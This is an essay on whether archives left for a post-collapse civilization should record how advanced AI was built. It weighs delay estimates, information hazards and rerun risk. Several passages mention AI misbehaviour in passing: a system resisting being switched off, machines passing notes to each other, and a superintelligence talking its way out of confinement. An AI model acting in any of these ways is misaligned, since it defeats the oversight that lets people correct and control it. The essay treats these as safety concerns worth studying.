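The expected value of a project to build advanced AI is V = w[(1 − r)b − rL] − c, where w is the chance that such AI is possible, r is the chance that it causes a disaster if built, b is the benefit if it does not, L is the loss if it does, and c is the cost of trying. If b is 100, L is 900 and c is 20, a government that had never heard of AI might put w at 10 percent and r at zero, which gives V = −10, so it would not try. If it then found a warning that convinced it AI had once existed, but only half convinced it of the danger, w might rise to 100 percent and r to 5 percent. V would then be 95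 − 45 − 20 = 30, and the warning would have made the project look worthwhile. To deter the government, the warning would have to persuade it that r was above 8 percent.

These numbers are invented, and a government that cared less about other people's losses would need even more persuading. The calculation shows why a half-believed warning could be worse than none. This risk is smaller if people would learn from ruins and old books that AI had existed, since a warning would then add little to w. Details of how AI was built might also make the danger more believable, but they would lower the cost of trying to build AI.

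MacAskill doubts that the memory of a catastrophe would make later generations much more careful. He does not think the world was better prepared for Covid-19 because of the 1918 influenza, let alone because of the sixth-century plague of Justinian. A reader replied that the response to Covid-19 was probably better than it would have been without earlier pandemics, and pointed to how quickly scientists developed vaccines.

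The speed of the vaccines is weak evidence about 1918, because much of the groundwork came from research on two related viruses that had caused outbreaks since 2002. But records of the 1918 influenza did help US officials plan for the next pandemic. In 2007, researchers used these records to compare American cities, and officials drew on their work. Cities that had closed schools and banned gatherings early, and for longer, tended to have fewer deaths. By 2007 hardly anyone could remember the influenza, and the public had largely stopped talking about it.

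So specialists can still learn from a disaster about 90 years later, if the records survive and somebody has a reason to look at them. That is encouraging for a detailed written warning, but less so for a popular story. However, those researchers belonged to a society that had never stopped training doctors or keeping death records. They also wanted to prevent another pandemic, while engineers who searched for records of AI might want to build it.

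## Could the knowledge of how to build AI be left out?

If archivists left out the knowledge of how to build AI, engineers who later searched their records for it would have less to work with. Secrecy has kept a dangerous recipe from later generations before. From the seventh century, Byzantine ships sprayed enemy fleets with a burning liquid called Greek fire, and the empire guarded the formula so closely that historians still don't know exactly what was in it. But few people ever knew that formula, and chemists in the 1940s invented napalm without it.

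Knowledge of how to build AI has four main parts: the fact that AI is possible, the algorithms, the training data and engineering skill, and chip manufacturing. Some of this knowledge could be written in a few sentences, and some has never been written down.

### The fact that AI is possible

A warning about AI has to reveal that somebody once built it, and later generations would probably learn this from old books and ruins anyway.

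Knowing that something can be built may be worth more to an engineer than many pages of detail. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) recalls Admiral William Leahy, the most senior American military officer at the end of the Second World War. Leahy had taught physics and chemistry, and he declared "as an expert in explosives" that the atomic bomb would never go off. After Hiroshima, anyone planning a bomb project knew that such a bomb could work.

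Until about 2020, many researchers expected language models to stop improving long before they became very useful, no matter how large they were. A later engineer could skip that debate after reading one sentence: "Train a large network to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, and keep making it bigger."

### Four pages of code

MacAskill thinks people are very unlikely to recover today's exact algorithms after a collapse unless somebody makes a special effort to record them. One reader of his essay replied that the most important algorithmic insights would fit in a small book, if its readers were willing to do a lot of work to apply them.

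They may need less than a small book. In February 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, published a program of about 200 lines that trains and runs a small language model of the same general type as GPT-2. At 50 lines a page, it would fill about four pages. Most AI code relies on large libraries of other people's software, but according to Julio in *Demystifying AI*, this program imports only three basic tools that come with the Python programming language, for handling files, mathematics and random numbers.

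The program starts with a list of people's names and turns each letter into a number. A small neural network predicts each letter from the ones before it. The program measures the error in each prediction, uses calculus to work out how much each of the network's 4,192 weights contributed to it, and adjusts them all slightly. After about a minute on a laptop, it can generate plausible new names.

In *microgpt*, Karpathy describes the file as the full algorithmic content of such a model and adds, "Everything else is just efficiency." That supports the small-book argument, but efficiency is most of the work in building a powerful system. A model with a trillion weights has about 240 million times as many as Karpathy's. Its makers have to divide the calculation among thousands of chips and keep it going when some of them fail. They also have to train the model further so that it can carry out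 tasks as well as predict text. A small book could explain the principles, but its readers would have to work out most of the details.

The basic method would be hard to suppress even if every copy of the code disappeared. The calculus in Karpathy's program is the chain rule, which dates from the 17th century, and engineers need it for many other purposes. Several researchers independently worked out how to use it to train neural networks in the 1970s and 1980s. The transformer design didn't come until 2017, but much of that delay was due to hardware, since researchers had started training large networks on fast graphics chips only a few years earlier.

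An archivist also controls only one archive. The algorithms are in textbooks, lecture notes and research papers all over the world, and the Arctic Code Vault very probably holds a version of them on film. If model weights survived in usable form, engineers could study or run a finished system without rediscovering how to train one.

### Data and skill

The training data is far too big for a small book. Meta trained its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. That is roughly 11 trillion words, enough to fill 110 million books of 100,000 words each. Google estimated in 2010 that people had published about 130 million different books by then.

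A rebuilding society that had lost the internet might therefore run short of text to train AI on before it ran short of ideas for building it. But nobody could deliberately leave out that text without also leaving out literature, science and history. The shortage would also end as people began to write to one another on computers again.

Engineering skill presents the opposite problem, because much of it was never in the record. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) tried to measure how much this skill matters. They compared how 809 language models, released between October 2022 and March 2025, scored on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and separated the effect of computing power from the effects of release date, developer and individual model.

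Some developers needed up to 61 times less computing power than others to reach the same score, mainly among smaller models. Even after allowing for developer and date, a model near the top of the range used computing power 41 times as efficiently as one near the bottom. If one company can get such different results with the same staff and notes, a written method must leave much of the result undetermined.

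But these figures probably overstate how much skill matters. A model may do badly on this test because its makers designed it for something else. Some developers also train small models on the answers of a larger "teacher" model, which a rebuilding society would not have.

Skill mattered less for the most capable models, where computing power accounted for 80 to 90 percent of performance. So a society with plenty of chips could at least partly make up for poor engineering by using more of them. A society with few chips would need the old engineers' skill more, but that skill would die with them whatever the archivists decided to keep.

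### Why people would go looking

Matt Putz raised another objection to MacAskill's essay. He expects a rebuilding society to invest heavily in recovering knowledge from the civilization before it. Historians would find the subject fascinating, and other people could make a great deal of money from it. Many of today's richest people got rich by anticipating which technologies would matter, and anyone who could learn from old records that software or the internet would become valuable would have the same advantage. Scientists would also gain from knowing which fields were about to become productive. Putz thinks people with these incentives might overcome serious obstacles, such as deciphering old hard drives.

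People have searched for an earlier civilization's knowledge before. In ninth-century Baghdad, wealthy patrons paid for translations of Greek science and medicine. The translator Hunayn ibn Ishaq searched Mesopotamia, Syria, Palestine and Egypt for one work by the physician Galen, who had been dead for more than 600 years, and found about half of it in Damascus. But Hunayn was looking for ink on parchment or papyrus, and a hard drive would probably be unreadable after 600 years.

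Some of the clues Putz has in mind don't need a working drive. For example, investors could learn where to put their money from an old newspaper that reported the price of an AI company's shares. Putz also expects it to become obvious very early that the previous civilization had reached something like artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. He thinks this would radically change how governments approached the technology and might make it easier to handle. But he notes that investment in AI could begin earlier the second time, because everyone would know how well it paid.

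An obvious gap in an archive might make people search harder for what is missing. If a library covered every branch of computing up to 2010 except neural networks, a curious reader would know which subject to investigate.

### What happened with the atomic bomb

The United States tried to publish the outline of a dangerous technology without the details. On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, it released an official account of the atomic bomb project by the Princeton physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth. The Smyth Report explained the general physics and described the main ways the project had tried to make material for a bomb. It left out nearly everything about how the bomb worked, and most of the chemistry and metallurgy. The report was partly meant to show scientists what they could discuss in public.

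Even small cuts were hard to make once the report was out. The first printing mentioned an unexpected problem that had nearly stopped the production reactors from working. Princeton University Press omitted that sentence from its edition a few weeks later, but the Russian translation included it. Anyone who compared the two American versions could also see which sentence the censors had wanted to hide.

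It is hard to tell how much the report, or simply knowing that a bomb was possible, helped later programmes. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, but it also had detailed plans from spies. Britain had sent scientists to work on the American project, so it knew much more than the report disclosed. It still took nearly six years from its decision in 1947 to build a bomb to its first test, while the Americans had needed about three years without knowing whether a bomb would work.

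In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi use such comparisons to argue that building a bomb takes more than information. American weapons designers told them they relied on judgement that newcomers acquired over years of working with experienced colleagues. Computer programs and drawings could not replace it. MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude that if designers stopped working and trained no successors, nuclear weapons could be partly "uninvented", so that later builders would have to invent them again instead of following instructions. Fogbank is a small example of this process.

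The slow pace of later programmes is weaker evidence than it looks, because none of the early ones could match the wartime project's funding and industrial resources. MacKenzie and Spinardi also accept that reinvention might be easier than invention, since people would know it could be done.

There is good evidence that the ideas, at least, are hard to withhold. In 1964 an American weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a nuclear bomb from public information. In less than three years they produced a design that the laboratory considered credible. Nielsen tells a similar story about Ted Taylor, a leading weapons designer. Taylor told an interviewer that he knew a way to make a crude bomb that was so simple he did not want to describe it. Peter Zimmerman, a physicist, read the interview and worked out a design himself.

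Neither case produced a weapon, because a design is useless without the right material. Nielsen considers it fortunate that no easy way to make that material is known and that governments control its distribution. Uranium shortages also slowed the Soviet programme, even though it had stolen plans. The closest equivalent in AI is advanced chips, which suggests that withholding the algorithms would hinder AI development less than a shortage of hardware would.

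AI would also be easier to reinvent than the bomb in one respect. Weapons designers could test a complete bomb only rarely and at great expense, but anyone with a computer can train a small model, see what went wrong and try again the same afternoon. People could rebuild the lost skill quickly by practising on small systems, although they would not learn everything about large ones that way.

### How much time the missing algorithms would buy

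Better algorithms let developers reach the same result with less computing power, so people without them could get there by using more. Suppose the lost algorithms had reduced the computing power needed by a factor F, and the amount of computing a dollar buys doubles every D years. If people spent the same amount of money and rediscovered nothing, the omission would delay them by:

delay = D × log₂F

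If F is 1,000 and D is 2.5 years, log₂1,000 is about 10, so the delay is 10 × 2.5, or about 25 years.

A factor of 1,000 is less extreme than it sounds. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Epoch AI's analysis of 231 models, found that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halved about every 8 months. At that rate, the computing power needed falls by a factor of 1,000 in less than seven years. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a similar rate, about threefold a year, from the falling prices of running AI models. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists both estimates alongside a guess of about fourfold a year by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts models that took different tests on a common scale, finds somewhat faster progress.

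MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives the highest estimate, that the compute needed to match an existing level of AI capability falls about 60-fold a year. Rebuilders would also be trying to match what their predecessors had done, but with a censored archive they could not read the leading developers' papers or study their models, as the developers covered by the estimate could.

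All these rates treat the savings as the same for every developer. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) shows that the savings depend heavily on how much computing power a developer has. An earlier study had put the total gain between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000-fold. Gundlach and colleagues removed improvements from a small modern model one at a time, measured how much more computing power it then needed, and added estimates from other research. They could account for a gain of less than 100-fold for small systems.

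Most of the difference seems to come from the transformer. Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers and an older type of network, the LSTM, at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computing power as the transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Extending the trend to the computing power that developers used in 2023 gives a total gain of about 3,360-fold. The transformer accounts for a factor of roughly 350, and a better rule for balancing the size of a model against the amount of training data contributes a further factor of 3.7. This is a long extrapolation, since the largest transformer in these experiments had only 29 million weights.

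Most of the value of ten years of progress in AI algorithms may lie in one network design and one rule of thumb. If so, a single surviving copy of a few pages could restore most of what was left out.

The table shows the delay in years for several values of F. The last column is for a society whose chips improve much more slowly than ours did.

| What the lost algorithms were worth | Computing per dollar doubles every 2 years | Every 2.5 years | Every 10 years |
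|---|---|---|---|
| 100-fold (upper limit for small systems) | 13 | 17 | 66 |
| 1,000-fold | 20 | 25 | 100 |
| 3,360-fold (extrapolated to 2023) | 23 | 29 | 117 |
| 22,000-fold (the earlier estimate) | 29 | 36 | 144 |

The real delay would probably be shorter, because people would not just wait for cheaper chips. Suppose researchers began to rediscover the algorithms only once the delay had started, but then progressed at the rate Epoch AI measured. They would gain 1.5 doublings a year from algorithms and 0.4 from hardware, and would make up a factor of 1,000 in about 5 years instead of 25. If their algorithms improved a quarter as fast, they would need about 13 years.

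They could also spend more. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power used to train notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year, mostly because developers bought more chips and ran them for longer. A society that did the same would make up the missing factor of 1,000 in about five years. It would need a strong reason to spend so much on an unproven technology, but evidence that AI had worked before might provide one.

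Twenty-five years would also add only about 5 to 14 percent to the time industry takes to recover in Blanco and colleagues' simulations.

### Would missing chip knowledge delay AI for longer?

Chip manufacturing is the least compact of the technical parts and the hardest to recover. Making an advanced processor takes many hundreds of steps, in factories that depend on specialist suppliers in several countries. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest patterns on the most advanced chips. Textbooks cover the general principles, but the details are trade secrets.

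Even the manufacturers may not know some of the details. When Intel builds a new factory, it copies the equipment and procedures of an earlier one as closely as it can. It calls this policy "Copy Exactly!" and follows it because small differences that nobody thought important have ruined chips before. People starting from a textbook would have no working factory to copy.

It took about 65 years to get from the transistor of 1947 to the graphics chips on which researchers trained large neural networks in 2012. Rebuilders might go faster because they would know that the effort was worthwhile and that silicon was a good material. Suppose they needed to improve their first crude chips a million-fold, or about 20 doublings. If good records let them double computing per dollar every 1.5 years instead of every 2.5 (both rates are invented), they would finish in 30 years instead of 50, so leaving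 the records out would delay them by 20 years. The gap could be much wider if people without records spent decades on a material or method that didn't work.

Losing the knowledge of how to make chips would also be harder to make up for than losing algorithms. People can compensate for a poor algorithm by using more chips, but only if someone knows how to make them. Excellent algorithms would compensate less for a lack of chips, since the gains that Gundlach and colleagues measured were small on small systems. And if people spent decades learning to make good chips, they would have time to rediscover the algorithms, so leaving out both kinds of knowledge might delay AI no longer than leaving out chip manufacture alone.

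Leaving out how to make chips would do much more harm, though. A society that forgot how to train neural networks could still use computers for nearly everything else. One that could not make chips would have no modern medical scanners, mobile phones or computer weather forecasts, and its scientists would have to do most of their calculations by hand or on bulky, unreliable machines. With every year of delay, more people would die who could have been saved by better medicine and storm warnings.

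Chipmaking is also hard to separate from the rest of industry. Like chips, most solar panels use purified silicon, and a society short of easily mined coal and oil might badly need solar power. Chip factories rely on lenses, vacuum pumps and pure chemicals that hospitals and laboratories use too. An archivist who removed everything that could help somebody make a chip would remove much of modern physics and chemistry.

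An archive could perhaps explain how to make chips like those of the 1980s, which were good enough for personal computers and many medical devices, and leave out only the later methods. That would spare people the worst of the loss while leaving them far short of the computing power that today's AI requires. However, they would still have a working chip industry and good reason to improve it. The later methods are also the ones a collapse would most likely erase anyway, because so few companies know them.

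## Should archives record how AI was built?

Leaving out the algorithms might delay a second attempt at advanced AI by a few years to a few decades. That delay could be worthwhile, but records that would help people build AI might also help them understand why it went wrong. Some people would record everything, some would leave out the dangerous technology, and some would save only AI safety research.

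### A black box for civilization

Ezell and colleagues propose putting an archive on the Moon, which they compare to an aircraft's black box. It would hold documents and images of the mistakes that led to the disaster, along with books, science and genetic data. They argue that people who knew in detail how the old world ended would take such dangers more seriously than we do, and might have a better chance of surviving them.

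*Surviving Global Risks Through the Preservation of Humanity’s Data on the Moon* (Turchin and Denkenberger, 2018) proposes a similar message for a non-human species that might evolve about 100 million years after our extinction. The message would explain how humanity died, what people did to prevent it and why that failed, ideally with a recording that ran until the end. A later AI builder could hardly learn about the failed precautions otherwise, because ruins would not show what people had tried.

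The best reason to keep everything is that nobody knows in advance which details will matter. If an archivist had saved OpenAI's first explanation of the attack on Hugging Face but thrown away the transcripts, nobody could have found out that the explanation was wrong.

Curators' prejudices also affect what they choose to keep. Ezell and colleagues cite the Golden Records that NASA put on its two Voyager probes in 1977, whose makers had to decide how to present humanity. To reduce such biases, Ezell and colleagues want curators to seek out knowledge that nobody has written down, including descriptions of technical processes. For AI, that would mean interviewing engineers about the tacit knowledge that a collapse would otherwise destroy. A record that included this knowledge would make AI easier to rebuild than today's books and files do.

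The comparison with a black box is a good argument for recording what AI systems did before the disaster, but it leaves open whether to store instructions for making them. A flight recorder stores the crew's voices and instrument readings, and investigators get the aircraft's plans from the manufacturer. Investigators also work with authorities that can ground every aircraft of the same type, but a rebuilt society might have nobody with that power over AI.

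A lunar archive might do some good even without a collapse. Lazarian, who helped propose one, says in *The moon is the perfect spot for humanity's offsite backup* (2022) that the project is meant to alert people today, particularly politicians, to how fragile civilization is.

### Leaving out the dangerous parts

*The Future Fund's Project Ideas Competition* (Beckstead, 2022) announced in February 2022 that the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund, would pay $5,000 for each new project idea it added to its list. In response to one proposal, *Create and distribute civilizational restart manuals*, a commenter wrote that people are more likely than nature to cause a collapse, and that they would do it with technology. An unselected sample of today's knowledge could therefore steer the next civilization into the same catastrophe, and an especially durable archive could do this to every civilization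 that followed.

A copy with harmful contents is worse if it lasts 10,000 years than if it rots in 50, although archivists usually treat durability as an advantage.

The commenter suggested saving information on thorium reactors but not uranium ones, and leaving out literature that glorifies war or natural death. AI was not among the examples, but the argument clearly applies to it. The examples show how hard it would be to choose what to save. A thorium reactor produces uranium-233, and the United States tested a bomb containing it in 1955, so the supposedly safe reactor would also give descendants a way to make nuclear weapons. Leaving out literature about death is aimed more at improving descendants' values than at preventing a collapse.

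An archive can also make a repeat more likely if it preserves technical knowledge but omits history. On his blog The Technium, the writer Kevin Kelly describes a "Library of Utility" on a mountain, which would contain the practical knowledge needed to rebuild civilization's technology but no history, old news or philosophy. Its readers could learn how to make computers without learning what happened to the civilization that made them before.

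### Can safety knowledge stand on its own?

The backup kits described in A_donor's *Preserving and continuing alignment research through a severe global catastrophe* are the closest thing to an archive of safety knowledge alone. Such an archive is attractive because, as a reader of MacAskill's essay pointed out, the worst inheritance would be full knowledge of how to build AI and none of how to control it. The Arctic Code Vault is already close to that. Storing extra copies of alignment research would improve the balance without censoring anything.

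Some alignment research would make sense to readers who knew nothing about how AI was built. The argument that a system with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, for example, applies to machines of any design. Accounts of particular failures need only a little more background. A paragraph about trained machines passing notes can convey much of what happened in July 2026.

The methods are much harder to separate from the systems. One of the most widely used is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers from a model, and engineers train a second model to predict which answer people will prefer. The engineers then adjust the first model so that its answers score well on those predictions. An explanation of this method has to cover what a model is and how training changes its weights. The reader would then know much of what is in Karpathy's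 four pages of code, as well as a good way to improve the resulting model. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred answers from a model trained this way, with 1.3 billion weights, to answers from GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

Interpretability research has the same problem. Researchers try to work out what a network is doing from its weights and internal activity, so their findings are meaningless without a description of the network. For most current systems, that means describing the transformer, the design that Gundlach and colleagues estimate accounted for most of the long-run gain from better algorithms.

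Another reader of MacAskill's essay found this overlap encouraging. If the methods for controlling AI resemble the methods for making it capable, people who rediscover one set will probably rediscover the other. An archive could then omit the methods and concentrate on the arguments and the failures. This reasoning is plausible unless the collapse happened because today's alignment methods failed, in which case rediscovering them would help little.

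Even a complete set of papers would leave out some of what alignment researchers know. One commenter on A_donor's plan doubted that newcomers could take over from experts, because intuitions built over years may be hard to learn from a text. MacAskill argues that skills such as small-scale farming should survive a collapse because so many people have them. But very few people do alignment research, and a disaster that killed 90 to 99 percent of humanity would probably kill most of them.

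Archivists could solve part of the problem by printing the arguments and the failures on paper and storing the methods in a form that only people with machine learning could read. Microsoft's glass would suit the methods because a machine-learning model has to decode it, although that makes it a poor medium for a warning. People who could read the glass would already have begun to build learning machines, so the methods would teach them less that was new about construction. The barrier might not hold, though, because a patient reader might find another way to decode the glass.

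### How knowledge of AI could do harm

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom classifies the ways true information can cause harm. Several of these apply to an archive about AI.

| Type of hazard | How the harm arises | Example from an AI archive |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Somebody uses detailed data, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly pathogen | Model weights, training code or chip recipes |
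| Idea | A general idea is enough for skilled people to work out the rest | The advice to train a large network on text and keep enlarging it |
| Attention | People notice an especially powerful possibility among many others | A monument that singles out AI from thousands of old technologies |
| Template | People copy an example | A history of how AI companies raised money and organized research |
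| Evocation | A vivid account stirs feelings that a dry one would not | A story about all-powerful machines, read by an ambitious ruler |
| Information-burying | Irrelevant material hides what matters | One page of warning among millions of other pages |
| Development | General progress makes harmful abilities possible | Textbooks on physics, mathematics and computing |

A full record would create every hazard in the table, including the risk that readers miss the warning among the other material. Leaving out the code and weights would remove most of the data hazard, but even a one-sentence warning creates an idea hazard and an attention hazard. Bostrom adds that repeating an already published idea can be harmful, because people can learn from the repetition which of the many published ideas are worth pursuing.

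Clumsy secrecy can also draw attention. In the 1980s the British government tried to ban *Spycatcher*, a memoir by the former intelligence officer Peter Wright. The book, which Bostrom calls rather dull, became a bestseller. He points out that people can respond to a hazard by putting less effort into spreading the information, without suppressing it. An archivist who never collected AI code would leave a less obvious gap than one who removed it from a finished collection.

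Leaving information out can cause harm. Bostrom uses the term "ideological hazard" for cases where a true statement misleads people because of something else they believe or don't know. For example, people who believed in evil spirits and were told that AI destroyed the old world might try to make the next one safe with an exorcism. He suggests that the best response to partial information may be to provide more of it, which is a reason for archives to record at least roughly what kind of machine AI was.

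Model weights differ from everything else in the archive because running them would bring the old AI back. Bostrom warns that a superintelligent system might talk its way out of confinement even if it could communicate only by text. MacAskill suggests preserving copies of aligned systems but expects this to be technically tricky. After an AI catastrophe, survivors would have little basis for deciding which systems had been aligned, so the weights are the easiest item to leave out.

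### What do we owe to descendants?

*Information hazard*, a topic page on the EA Forum, divides the question of whether to suppress harmful knowledge into moral and factual parts. The moral part includes whether knowledge is good in itself and whether restricting people's liberty is wrong. The factual part is what suppression would achieve.

One objection to withholding knowledge is that descendants never agreed to it. Another is that the archivists would belong to the civilization that had just destroyed itself, so they would be poorly qualified to judge what others can handle. On some theories of well-being, not knowing the most important facts about your own life makes it worse, even if the truth would be painful. Bostrom's example is a dying mother who has not heard that her son has been killed in a war. A society that did not know how its predecessor ended might be missing something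 as important.

But that is a better argument for telling people about the disaster than for giving them instructions for building AI. The mother's knowledge would mainly affect herself, while somebody who built a dangerous AI would put everyone at risk, including people who had never heard of the archive. Few of us would think an archivist wronged descendants by leaving out the smallpox genome, even though scientists have already published it. AI is a harder case because it could also bring new medicines, and the people who went without them would also have had no say in the decision to leave the instructions out.

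One reply is that descendants should get everything and decide for themselves. In the discussion of *Civilization Recovery Kits*, a commenter objects that a civilization can stop and reflect only if it is wise and coordinated enough, and thinks ours clearly is not. The proposal's author admits to not knowing how to change humanity's direction. In practice, whichever group built AI first would make the choice for all descendants. The commenter still expects preserving information to do more good than harm.

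An archive could omit how to build AI without being dishonest if it said plainly what its makers had left out and why. This would draw attention to the gap, but it would follow the rule Sandia's experts set for nuclear waste warnings, that every message should be true. Planting false instructions would be much worse, since an engineer who discovered the trick would have good reason to distrust the warning too. Bostrom thinks the strongest reason for uncompromising openness may be that norms of truthfulness are fragile and convenient exceptions weaken them.

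It is also unclear who should decide. Bostrom describes two possible responses to information hazards without choosing between them. One is to defend free inquiry. The other is to judge more carefully which knowledge to promote, with outsiders' help, because scholars are likely to favour their own fields. He also quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who argued that people with access to secrets gain status and power from them. AI researchers might therefore want to preserve too much, out of pride, while their companies might want to withhold embarrassing records. A panel that included historians, teachers and people who had opposed AI would have a better mix of motives, although nobody on it could speak for the archive's future readers.

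### When another archive includes it

An agreement to leave out how AI was built would fail if a single archive broke it, and many archives already exist. Turchin and Denkenberger describe at least seven separate projects, including Keo, a planned satellite that would return to Earth after 50,000 years. One of them, the Arch Mission Foundation, told Scientific American that its Lunar Library would stay on the Moon forever. Odysseus, a Moon lander that touched down in February 2024, carried a data storage unit designed in Florida, according to Astronomy's *How the Moon can save Earth*.

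The more archives there are, the more likely it is that one will include something harmful, even if everybody running them means well. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this problem the unilateralist's curse. In their model, each of N people can take some step alone, and each estimates its value to the world with a random error. If the step is in fact harmful and each person has a chance p of wrongly judging it beneficial, the chance that at least one person takes it is:

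P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

Suppose the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the step's true value is −1. Each person then has about a 16 percent chance of mistakenly judging the step beneficial. If four people act independently, the chance that at least one takes the step is about 50 percent, and with ten people it is about 82 percent.

The hydrogen bomb is a real example. Bostrom and colleagues report that until the late 1970s, only four governments are thought to have known how it worked, and all four kept it secret. Then staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced the mechanism together and published it. They thought secrecy left nuclear policy to an elite, and that ending it was worth the risk of helping more countries get the bomb.

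Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this position should need more than a slightly favourable estimate to act. In one version of their model, where a step is as likely to be good as bad, members of a group of four do best to act only on an estimate of at least 1, while a person acting alone would need only an estimate above zero. Another remedy is for everyone to vote and accept the result. In 1974 American microbiologists stopped certain experiments on DNA until they could discuss the dangers, and a conference at Asilomar in California agreed on guidelines the following February. The people who run long-term archives are few enough to hold a similar meeting now. Survivors might be unable to contact one another, in which case each could follow a rule of including knowledge of how to build AI only if they believed most of the others would.

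*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that people who defied the majority, such as Harriet Tubman, who helped enslaved people escape, have often done a great deal of good. Bostrom and colleagues concede that their principle might not have improved history overall. But the paper that raises the objection accepts that particular caution is justified in areas such as weapons technology. Instructions for building an AI that had just wrecked civilization would surely belong in that category.

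The model assumes that everyone at least considers the common good. But GitHub's rules for its Arctic Code Vault in Svalbard included no test for danger, so the tools for building AI probably went in without anyone assessing them. Other archivists can't remove them, but they can print many more copies of the warning than there are of the code, and store some where people would look before they reached the vault.

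### The risk of a second attempt

How much any of this matters depends on how dangerous the second attempt would be. MacAskill uses the term "Sisyphus risk" for the extra existential risk that comes from having to develop advanced AI again after a setback. The name comes from the figure in Greek myth who had to push a boulder uphill again and again. In his model, each run through this dangerous period has a probability p of ending in an existential catastrophe. If it does not, there is a probability q that some disaster sets technology back by at least a century, and people have to start again. If every run carries the same risks, the overall probability E of an existential catastrophe is:

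E = p + (1 − p)qE, which gives E = p / (1 − (1 − p)q)

The philosopher Toby Ord puts existential risk this century at about one in six, or 17 percent. If p is 17 percent and q is 10 percent, E is 0.17 / (1 − 0.83 × 0.1), or about 18.5 percent, so the possibility of reruns adds only 1.5 percentage points. If q were 50 percent, E would be about 29 percent.

MacAskill suspects that developing AI again after a collapse would be more dangerous than the first time, because he thinks our society is on course to handle AI unusually well. A rebuilt society might have a worse government and fewer natural resources. In one of his examples, AI risk is 5 percent the first time and 20 percent the second, with a 10 percent chance of a setback in between. The possible second attempt then adds about 2 percentage points of risk, which is 40 percent of the original risk.

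In MacAskill's model, the setback comes after people have built superintelligent AI and successfully aligned it. A war or pandemic then destroys their civilization, and the survivors lose a solution that had worked. After an AI catastrophe, there would be no such solution to lose. To cover that case, let f be the chance that the first run ends in an AI disaster that leaves people able to rebuild, and let r be the rerun risk. Ignoring setbacks from other causes:

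E = p + fr

If p is 10 percent, f is 5 percent and r is 20 percent, E is 11 percent. A warning that cut r to 17 percent would reduce E by only 0.15 percentage points, so people alive before the disaster would do better to prevent the disaster. For the survivors, the first run is over and the remaining risk is r, so the same warning would reduce their risk by 3 percentage points. The people alive before the disaster could write the best warning, but they have less reason to write it than the survivors do.

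A reader of MacAskill's essay objected that the risk may be unknown without being random. Unlike a fair coin, a coin with two heads or two tails lands the same way every time, even though nobody knows which kind it is before the first toss. If alignment is like such a coin, a society that solved it once would solve it again, and there would be no rerun risk.

After a failed first run, the same reasoning suggests that the next would fail too, since a coin that has landed tails would do so again. Another reader thought the truth probably lay in between, with several possible levels of risk. Suppose there is an even chance that AI is safe however people build it, and an even chance that each attempt has a 40 percent risk of disaster. Before the first attempt, the risk is 20 percent. After a success it falls to 15 percent, because success is some evidence that AI is safe. After a disaster it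 rises to 40 percent, because safe AI would not have caused one.

The result would recur only if people built AI the same way. If a particular method always fails, a warning that identifies it precisely could save later builders, whereas a vague one might not stop them from choosing it again. This is a good argument for recording something about how AI was built, but a description that lets an engineer recognize a method can be much shorter than one that lets somebody use it.

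### Which would come first, safety or power?

Ezell and colleagues hope that later generations will practise differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones so that the protective ones arrive first. An archive would affect this order because it could speed up work on both building AI and controlling it.

Suppose a rebuilding society with no archive would develop dangerous AI 50 years after its first computers, and reliable ways to control it after 60. The table shows how different archives might change those times. All the numbers are invented.

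| Archive | Dangerous AI after | Reliable control after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 years | 60 years | Control comes 10 years too late |
| Safety knowledge only | 50 years | 45 years | Control comes 5 years early |
| Full record, if the missing algorithms are hard to rediscover | 25 years | 30 years | Control comes 5 years too late |
| Full record, if people would soon rediscover them anyway | 45 years | 30 years | Control comes 15 years early |

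In these examples, alignment research saves readers 15 years if they have no description of the old systems and 30 years if they do. A full record is therefore better than safety knowledge alone only if it speeds up work on control by more than it speeds up AI development. If readers would quickly rediscover how to build AI, omitting this from the archive would delay them only a little, and they would understand much less.

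A reader of MacAskill's essay wondered whether keeping knowledge of how to build AI might help if a shortage of computing power was holding AI back. People who knew the algorithms could then study small, weak systems for years before they had enough chips to build a dangerous one. However, nothing would force them to spend those years on safety, and a government that knew what the algorithms could do might use that time to build chip factories.

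### When would the extra knowledge be worth including?

The choice between recording and omitting can be reduced to a rough calculation. As an illustration, suppose the rerun risk is 20 percent, and a warning without construction knowledge has a 30 percent chance of being heeded. If people heed it, the risk halves. The expected risk is then:

0.20 × (1 − 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.17, or 17 percent

Now suppose that adding construction knowledge makes a disaster a tenth more likely, so the starting risk is 22 percent, but also makes the warning more convincing. If h is the new chance that people heed it, the addition pays only if:

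0.22 × (1 − 0.5h) < 0.17, which means h > 0.45

The chance that people heed the warning would have to rise from 30 percent to more than about 45 percent. The table shows how this threshold depends on the harm that the construction knowledge does.

| Increase in the starting risk | Chance of being heeded must exceed |
|---|---|
| 2% | 33% |
| 5% | 38% |
| 10% | 45% |
| 20% | 58% |
| 50% | 87% |
| 70% or more | No chance is high enough |

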